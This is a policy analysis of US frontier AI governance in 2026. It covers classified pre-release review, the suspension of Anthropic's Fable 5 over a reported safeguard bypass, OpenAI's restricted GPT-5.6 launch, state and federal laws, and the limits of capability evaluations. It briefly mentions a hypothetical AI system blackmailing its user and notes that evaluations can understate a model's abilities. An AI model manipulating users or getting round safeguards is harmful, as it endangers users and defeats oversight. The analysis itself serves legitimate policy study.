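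A 30-day review period makes the work more manageable than a 90-day one. Lawfare cites Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months, and questions whether the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has enough resources to review so many. At that rate, reviewers would have about six models at a time if each review took 90 days, and about two if it took 30.

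### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced a frontier model offline for the first time, using a different legal power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, the two were the same model, but Mythos had looser safeguards and was available only to a small group of vetted partners for cyber defence.

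On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Ball wrote that Anthropic had about 90 minutes' warning. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

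Anthropic said at first that the government had given no specific details of its concern, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disables most advanced AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Gold later explained that the government acted after a partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government worried that the bypass gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos.

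Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying that the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos and that several less capable models, including some from other developers, produced the same results. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts more harmless coding work. The company says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but this account may leave out reservations that CAISI's researchers had.

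The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA.

The two sides agreed that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards but disagreed about whether the safeguards worked. A capability benchmark can't settle that, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model and should get the same score with their filters off. Officials needed to know how much extra help an attacker could get from this bypass.

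Anthropic has since proposed a way to answer that question, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

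If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the June bypass would score low on the first criterion. The government would still have to decide what score justifies taking a model offline.

The bypass doesn't fully explain the order, which also covered Mythos 5, a model the public couldn't use. It also doesn't explain the focus on foreigners, since an American can exploit a weak safeguard too. In *The Cognitive Revolution*'s "Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI", Ball says the official explanation kept shifting and ended with Anthropic's plan to extend access to SK Telecom, a South Korean company. That explanation would better fit an order about foreign nationals. According to Steptoe, Ball couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. The administration was already fighting the company in court over a separate attempt to label it a "supply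 chain risk".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked the company to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' source said the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. According to Axios, the government had not previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

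OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Steptoe notes that the list of companies wasn't public and that companies had no way to apply.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* accepts the limits as a short-term step but objects to making them the long-term default, partly because they keep the best tools from cyber defenders. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". On 8 July the administration permitted a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

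OpenAI's point about defenders is a problem for the whole position, because a head start helps only the organisations on the list. A regional power company that isn't on it can't use the model to find flaws before the broad release, and may then face attackers who have the same tool. Repairs to shared software would protect the company, but flaws in its own systems would remain.

The case also shows how much a company's threshold can differ from the government's. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI placed it below its "Critical" level. The government wanted restrictions anyway. Both judgments may have been reasonable, because a model can fall short of "Critical" and still be as capable as Mythos. But OpenAI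 couldn't have predicted the government's decision from any published rule.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August, and CBS News reported soon afterwards that they had finished the framework. Semafor wrote that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic but didn't plan to release the details. People familiar with the matter told Politico that the framework would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt lower-cost software.

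CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Conner (2026) reported the same on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions* and listed basic questions that remain open: which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the voluntary White House Accord that followed in September and a new interagency group, announced on 4 October, that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On 3 December officials met the Accord's signatories to set dates for its controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these steps has made the NSA's threshold public.

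Anthropic has given the clearest account of what a developer has agreed to. When it announced Fable 5's return, the company promised government partners early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The partners can test the model and its safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant bypasses of the safeguards and to provide computing power for joint research. It says the arrangement builds on nearly two years of pre-release testing with the government.

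These promises go further than the order because they cover safeguards as well as capability and aren't limited to hacking. However, they leave open what happens if the government's testers find something alarming. The results may also stay secret. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

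### Secret thresholds and rights of appeal

The government has a good reason to keep some of the review secret. Semafor's columnist argues that the framework is mainly useful for giving the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could be valuable for both cyber-attack and defence. Publishing the exact tests might also show foreign hackers which methods the NSA knows about, and it would let a developer train its model to score just below the threshold.

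Ball objects that secrecy hides the rule from the people who have to follow it. Most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance, so they may not know whether the model they are training is covered. In Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, he argued that even the administration didn't know what safety standards would satisfy it. (Ball had by then announced that he was joining OpenAI, so he was not a neutral observer of that launch.)

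Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that security review before release is reasonable in principle and proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. Officials could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review and keep the tests secret. Export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, have been public for decades, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. Her proposal would answer most of Semafor's argument, because a foreign hacker would learn little from knowing that the NSA cares about automated cyber-attacks.

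She also wants a time limit on each review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another part of the government. The public would get yearly figures on how many models the agencies reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the agencies decided. An appeal would have helped Anthropic in June. The company's main argument, that weaker models could do the same things, was a technical claim that an independent reviewer might have checked in days.

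The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres that already do classified work and take no money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. Using these centres would avoid the conflict of interest that Lorica worried about with evaluators paid by companies, but it would add a step to a 30-day review.

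Secrecy is hardest to justify in the choice of trusted partners. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in early August and found no published criteria for joining them. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, imagines the government giving a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened, but under the order as written, the party denied the model might never find out. The Federation wants the government's standards institute to publish criteria based on what an organisation does, which wouldn't reveal anything about the NSA's tests.

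### Whether this is licensing in all but name

Ball and Conner call the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Thezvi agrees, and expects any company with a relevant model to take part if it understands its own interests. The White House denies this, saying in a post quoted by PBS that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The table compares the order and the two cases with an ordinary licence.

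| An ordinary licence | The order of 2 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to get permission | Ruled out | Export controls, imposed after release | None; OpenAI agreed to a request |
| Official approval before public release | Not required | Needed for the return of Fable 5 | Needed in practice |
| A standard that applicants can read | Classified | None published | None published |
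| A time limit | 30 days of government access, then none | None stated; lasted 18 days | None stated; lasted about two weeks |
| A right of appeal | None | None used; the company negotiated | None used; the company negotiated |

The second row is the best evidence for Ball and Conner's argument. In June neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could offer its best model to the public until officials agreed. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its restrictions voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, but OpenAI accepted them two weeks after a competitor's models went offline. The timing doesn't prove that the suspension led OpenAI to accept them, because Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the suspension.

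However, both cases happened before the framework existed, so they may be a poor guide to how it works now. The order also gave the government no new power over developers. Just Security's article notes that the order invokes no statute, and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system without one. The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic because existing export controls cover access by foreigners. Anthropic could have kept both models running for Americans if its software had been able to check users' nationality, so the government's power to stop a domestic release depended partly on that gap.

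"Licensing in all but name" is a fair description of what happened to the most capable models in June 2026. Since August, outsiders have been unable to tell whether it still applies, because nobody has published a list of covered models or the terms of their release. In one respect the arrangement is worse than licensing, because an applicant for a licence can usually find out what the requirements are.

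Another article in Just Security supports review and praises the classified benchmark, but calls the failure to make review mandatory the order's main flaw, because developers can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. The Lawfare article argues that the cyber threat makes the order's drawbacks worth accepting, even though it expects officials to be able to favor some companies over others.

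Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to write the rules. In a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote of Congress to overturn the decision. Either change would fix much of what went wrong in June, but it would require a new law giving the government power over releases, which supporters of voluntary review had hoped to avoid.

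## The case against a gate: disclosure and audit, or rules for uses

Anthropic and Conner want Congress to let the government block dangerous releases. Two other groups think a release shouldn't depend on what a model can do. One says nobody knows enough yet to set capability thresholds, so developers should disclose their methods and results, report incidents and let outsiders audit them. The other says harm depends on who uses a model and in what setting, so the law should regulate uses, make those responsible pay for harm, and strengthen defences. Better tests might persuade supporters of disclosure to accept a gate, but supporters of use rules would object even if the tests were perfect.

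### Trust but verify

Regulating AI early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an "evidence dilemma". For example, an early law barring the release of any model that passed Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests would have held back the company's models without clear evidence that they were dangerous.

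Singer and his co-authors, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, want regulation to produce the evidence that lawmakers lack. Companies have much of the expertise, so they would design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies would then check their claims. (One of the authors now works at the California office that receives incident reports, and another at Anthropic.)

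So far, regulation has relied more on trust than on verification. The idea comes from an earlier expert report for California, which also recommended third-party audits. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither California's law nor New York's final one requires them. Singer and colleagues accept that California's law shouldn't be "the final chapter". They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to get enough information about serious incidents. They also expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before allowing its deployment, and a government that required this would be operating a gate.

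Under this approach, it isn't obvious when lawmakers would have enough evidence for stricter rules. Singer and colleagues note that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, because models have exploited unknown software flaws and got into databases without authorisation. A supporter of licensing can fairly ask what else has to happen before licensing is justified. A disclosure law could address this by listing in advance the findings that would trigger stricter rules, much as an if-then commitment does for a company.

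### What the state laws require

The table compares the main American measures as they stood in early December 2026. It includes New York's original bill because legislators later removed its bar on release.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What they must do | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report incidents | The developer's own framework |
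| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million in computation, and of some smaller copies | Publish safety plans; report incidents | The developer's own finding of unreasonable risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended; in force from January 2027 | Same thresholds as SB 53 | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer's own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, a House bill | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Publish a framework and reports; the upper tiers also need outside audits | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
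| White House Accord, voluntary | Its six signatories | Set up internal controls, outside evaluation and a board committee | The company's own decision |

SB 53 doesn't make any test result a bar to release, but a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. If the framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold without certain safeguards, a release without them would break the law. The company writes the framework and can change it. Because the promises in it are legally binding, the company also has a reason to promise less. About eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, though the timing doesn't show that the law was the reason.

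New York's legislature originally went further with its RAISE Act, which prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to National Law Review, the act also covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, if their computation cost more than $5 million. It would therefore have applied to some companies that copied a frontier model cheaply.

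New York's RAISE Act still included the bar on release when the governor signed it in December 2025. Michael Atleson, a lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, called the duty to put safeguards in place before deployment "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks. Amendments then removed the bar, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The final law also lacks the yearly outside audit that an early version required.

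The loss was smaller than it sounds because, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the bar applied to models that the developer itself judged too risky. An optimistic company could therefore have released almost anything. But a company that recognised an unreasonable risk and released the model anyway would have broken the law. Under the amended law, that company can report the risk truthfully and release the model, unless its own framework forbids the release.

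New York still differs from California in having an oversight office, within its Department of Financial Services, and in how soon incidents must be reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's deadline as 72 hours. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death.

Illinois's SB 315 follows California's model. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, when Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three states' legislation with a federal draft. The draft covered only companies that met a minimum revenue, while the state laws apply a revenue test only to their heavier duties.

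Even disclosure rules can be hard to pass. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. It passed a House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate.

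### Audits and an emergency power

The FRONTIER Act would add outside checks to disclosure. The bill covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is good enough. The evaluator's judgement is the more important check, because a company could pass the audit by following a weak framework.

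Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that the bill would set obligations according to what a system can do. This is true only of the frameworks, in which each developer has to identify the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities. Computation and money determine which companies have to write these frameworks.

The evaluator would apply the FRONTIER Act's unusual standard, under which a developer has reduced the risk enough if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The earlier model, whose risk of a $1 trillion disaster amounted to an expected harm of $10 billion, would meet the standard if its expected benefits were $30 billion. British nuclear regulators set a fixed limit on the risk of death to the public, and a plant can't justify a higher risk by selling more electricity. The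 benefit test would be most lenient towards the most useful models, which are often the most capable ones.

The bill does more to address Lorica's worry that evaluators will go easy on the companies that pay them. An evaluator would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to fall short of the standard, unless it had identified the problem, recommended an adequate fix, and been ignored. Being lenient would therefore put its licence at risk, at least if somebody discovered the failure.

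According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an evaluator that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

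This would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The clause might have prevented something like the suspension of Fable 5, although the Commerce Department could still claim other grounds, such as foreigners' access to the technology. The bill does contain one gate before release, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without registering. But to register, the developer provides details such as its address and owners, and nothing about the model.

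The bill's most disputed clause would, as introduced, stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. A state licensing law doesn't clearly fall under any of those three categories, so courts might have to decide whether a state could still pass one.

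Opponents fear that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill's June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws with stronger protections, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

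### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them independently. A committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure someone fixes any problems.

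The accord sets no threshold and gives nobody outside the company the power to stop a release. It also names no official auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Audit findings go to the board, and none of the four layers requires publication. This makes the accord a weak form of disclosure, since an outsider may never learn that an audit went badly. Its signatories acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

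### Regulating the company instead of the model

A developer can be dangerous even if none of its models crosses a capability threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine a company with two models. One is a sophisticated autonomous agent without access to dangerous, non-public biology data. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. Tests might show that neither is very dangerous alone, yet the two could be dangerous together. Some risks don't come from a model at all. A foreign spy could steal a secret training method, or an employee the company failed to vet could sabotage its safety systems.

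Ball and the legal scholar Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample law applies to anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. The FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold covers three years of spending, so it would reach companies that spend about a third as much a year. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare large AI developers to banks, because a failure in a bank's processes can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight, whereas a drug already shipped can't usually become riskier because of what its manufacturer does later.

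They also object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger. Experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and some of those properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. A developer whose duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability has a reason not to look for one. This would be especially harmful now, because the public depends on developers' own research to learn what their models can do.

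Their point about incentives is a strong objection to a law that relies on what the developer finds. The objection is much weaker when an independent laboratory tests every new model, as under the invented rule, because the developer can't avoid those tests by choosing not to run its own.

A rule about spending also settles only which companies the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their trigger is compatible with light or strict duties, so a legislature could use it and still require every covered company to get approval before a release. Their proposal is an argument against using capability to decide who is covered, and supporters of licensing could adopt it. But a spending rule would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan see exempting small companies as an advantage because it spares start-ups compliance costs and saves regulators time.

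### What disclosure can't stop

The main objection to disclosure is that it doesn't stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Suppose a developer finds a one-in-fifty chance that its new model will help someone kill thousands of people. It publishes an accurate report and releases the model the same day. SB 53 wouldn't forbid the release unless the developer's own framework did.

Publication on the day of release also leaves outsiders no time to respond. The FRONTIER Act would let a developer publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If the law required publication four weeks before deployment, other researchers could check the results and the targets of likely attacks could prepare. This would not require agreement on a threshold. Incident reports come after the harm has begun, though a report within 72 hours can help officials contain an attack or warn other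 companies.

Supporters reply that disclosure gives customers, courts and legislators the information they need to put pressure on a company. The best recent evidence for this is probably METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, in which METR questioned the company's claim to be below its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic later declared the threshold met and delayed its next training run, but it's unclear how much the review contributed to either decision. Anthropic had also given METR access voluntarily and chose the length of the delay itself, so a company that wanted to hurry could have refused access and skipped the delay.

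An emergency power like the FRONTIER Act's would partly address the objection. But officials must first find that a catastrophe is present or impending, and the clearest evidence of that may be an attack. The power would also do little about a model whose weights were already public.

### Why the setting matters

Supporters of use rules object instead that a law about models regulates the wrong thing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that people usually can't tell whether a model is safe without knowing the context in which it is used. Their example is a criminal who asks a chatbot to write a persuasive email. The text might be identical to honest marketing. The criminal makes it fraudulent by adding a link or attachment afterwards, which the chatbot has no access to. The chatbot therefore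 can't refuse such requests from criminals without also refusing honest customers. An email filter can do better because it can examine the link. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) favored making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm over restricting who can build or obtain powerful models. Defenders of open models also object that licensing would concentrate control of AI in a few companies and governments, as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued. A rule about uses avoids this problem because it applies to a bank that uses AI to approve loans whether the bank rents a closed model or downloads an open one.

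Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that safety is often a property of the system around a model, but they conclude that the law should regulate the companies that build most of those systems. So the importance of the surrounding system doesn't by itself determine what the law should cover.

Phishing also suits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because writing the email is the easy part of the crime. A model that finds an unknown software flaw and writes the program to exploit it has done the difficult part. The setting still matters, since the target may have other defences, but a model's danger depends less on what the user adds when the model can do more of the work.

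### Experience with rules for uses

Rules for uses can affect far more people than rules for models, though they sound less burdensome because they leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill, HB 1709, which would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI that influenced "consequential" decisions in fields such as employment, banking and health care. The bill covered developers, distributors and every business user too large to qualify officially as a small business.

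The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include small steps towards a larger one. A company that advertised a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment for the post, because the platform's algorithm affects who sees it. It might have to write another if it used a chatbot to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such paperwork would discourage companies from using AI at all or leave senior managers to decide every use, even though the benefits of a new technology often come from many people experimenting with it.

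HB 1709 was a badly drafted example, and a narrower law could cover only final decisions about loans or medical treatment. But Colorado, which did enact a law on high-risk uses in 2024, replaced it in May 2026 with one that mainly requires giving people notice. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the state replaced the law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

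Legislators can combine rules for uses with rules for developers. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the businesses and people who use AI. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, proposes a similar division in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. States would handle issues like fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and the federal government would handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

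Rules for uses are weakest against people who ignore the law. Attacking a power grid is already a crime, and a duty to write an impact assessment won't deter a foreign hacker who commits it. The rules also do little if a model acts against its user's wishes. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that blackmails the person using it. The user can't detect that tendency in advance, and only the developer could have removed it during training.

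### Liability and defences

Liability rules can hold developers responsible without requiring regulators to set a threshold. In an invented example, $10 million of extra safeguards would reduce the chance of a $2 billion loss from 2% to 1%. The safeguards would prevent an expected $20 million of harm, so a company that would have to pay for the loss has a reason to buy them. The company can also use knowledge of its model that no agency has. Lau and colleagues report that the business group Leadership Now Project wants liability rules for AI, but also wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

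Liability works well for losses that a company can afford, but it gives too little incentive to prevent the largest harms, as the example of the $1 trillion disaster showed. Victims may also struggle to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without the model, especially if the attacker used several tools or ran an open-weight model that left no records with its developer. A legislature could require companies to carry insurance for losses they can't pay. But an insurer would want to know what a model could do before covering it, and if the law prohibited release without insurance, the insurer would in effect be running a capability gate.

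Defences work even when the attacker is anonymous and can't be sued. Companies can repair software, banks can improve their fraud detection, and firms that sell synthetic DNA can check who is ordering dangerous sequences. These measures also protect against attackers who use foreign or stolen models, which an American release gate can't control. But defences take time to build, and the people building them need to know what to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended that developers' adversarial testing focus on early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. Supporters of resilience therefore still need dangerous-capability evaluations, even if they would use the results to prepare the targets and still allow the model to be released.

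## Whether tests can show that an ability is absent

People preparing defences need evaluations to reveal what models can do. It is much harder to establish that a model can't do something, as a developer making an inability argument must. A model that takes over a test network without cheating has the ability to do so, but if it fails, the testers know only that it couldn't do so with the tools, instructions and time they gave it.

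Testers' failure to find an ability is stronger evidence that it is absent if their methods would usually have found it. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model can take over five of the twenty networks in the invented rule, and testers try to get it to do so but fail. The chance that the model has the ability falls to about 4% if their methods find such abilities nine times in ten when they are present, but only to about 18% if they find them half the time. A law might reasonably let the release go ahead in the first case and block it in the second. Testers seldom know their detection rate, but experiments have shown several ways in which they can miss an ability, and roughly how large the errors can be.

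### Better tools and further training

People can improve a model a good deal after its main training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews published results for techniques such as giving a model a web browser or asking it to reason step by step, and estimates how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold one, although any further training they needed typically used less than 1% of the original computation. One small model that had learned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine beat GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, even though GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. Davidson and his co-authors ran no experiments of their own and didn't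 have high confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains also applied only to particular kinds of task.

Later experiments found similar gains in hacking. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with only eight hours on one high-end chip and no help from experts or stronger models. Those resources were enough to improve an open-weight model's performance on hacking challenges written for high-school students by more than 40% relative to its starting point. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that further training raised a smaller open model's score from 2.0% to 7.7% on challenges from a New York University competition.

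Neither model was at the frontier even then, so today's models may gain more or less. According to Wei and colleagues, the reported tests of OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet included repeated attempts at hacking challenges but none of the other improvements in the study.

### How long the model may work

Testers usually limit how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model can read and write during a task. A model that runs out fails the task, even if it was making progress.

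*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these limits matter. The researchers, mostly from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six frontier models larger budgets than usual on five tests and let them submit more than one answer. The table shows the average gain over the largest budget evaluators typically use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
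|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench, computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 (on the test's own scale) |

Individual models varied widely around the two large averages. The gains on the computer and software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. On the medical test, however, a budget 600 times larger made almost no difference. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or trying out an attack.

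Hacking scores can keep rising as models are given more tokens. McFadyen and her co-authors used AISI's results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that bigger budgets raised scores on a test of attack but did not meaningfully improve them on a test of defence.

If a score is still rising when the test ends, the model's real ability is higher than the score. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break into all of The Last Ones, one of AISI's test networks. No model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every attempt at 20 million would have concluded that no model could do it.

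The error can be large enough to reverse a conclusion about safety. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. In the earlier safety-margin example, a 2-hour result seemed to leave eight months before models reached the 8-hour threshold. If that result came from a test with the smaller budget, the model might already be past the threshold.

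Testers can afford larger tests up to a point. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* put the average cost of a 50-million-token attempt at around $10. But each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain costs more than the last. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, another 25-fold increase would bring it to 55%, at about $250 an attempt. That would strain the budget of a tester running thousands of attempts, but a criminal with one valuable target could easily afford it.

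### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to a task through a program called a harness, which passes information to the model, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses.

The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that tests whether a player can work out the rules, not whether a model is dangerous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. With that harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. A harness that used OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long conversations raised the best score to 99.9%, and the run cost less. Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even when its reasoning effort was set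 to "none", so the choice of harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned.

OpenAI had found the same problem in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and its oldest messages when the history grew too long. With the reasoning kept and the history summarised, the model scored 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because the low score was puzzling and unflattering, but a developer whose model does badly at hacking has less reason to look for a better harness.

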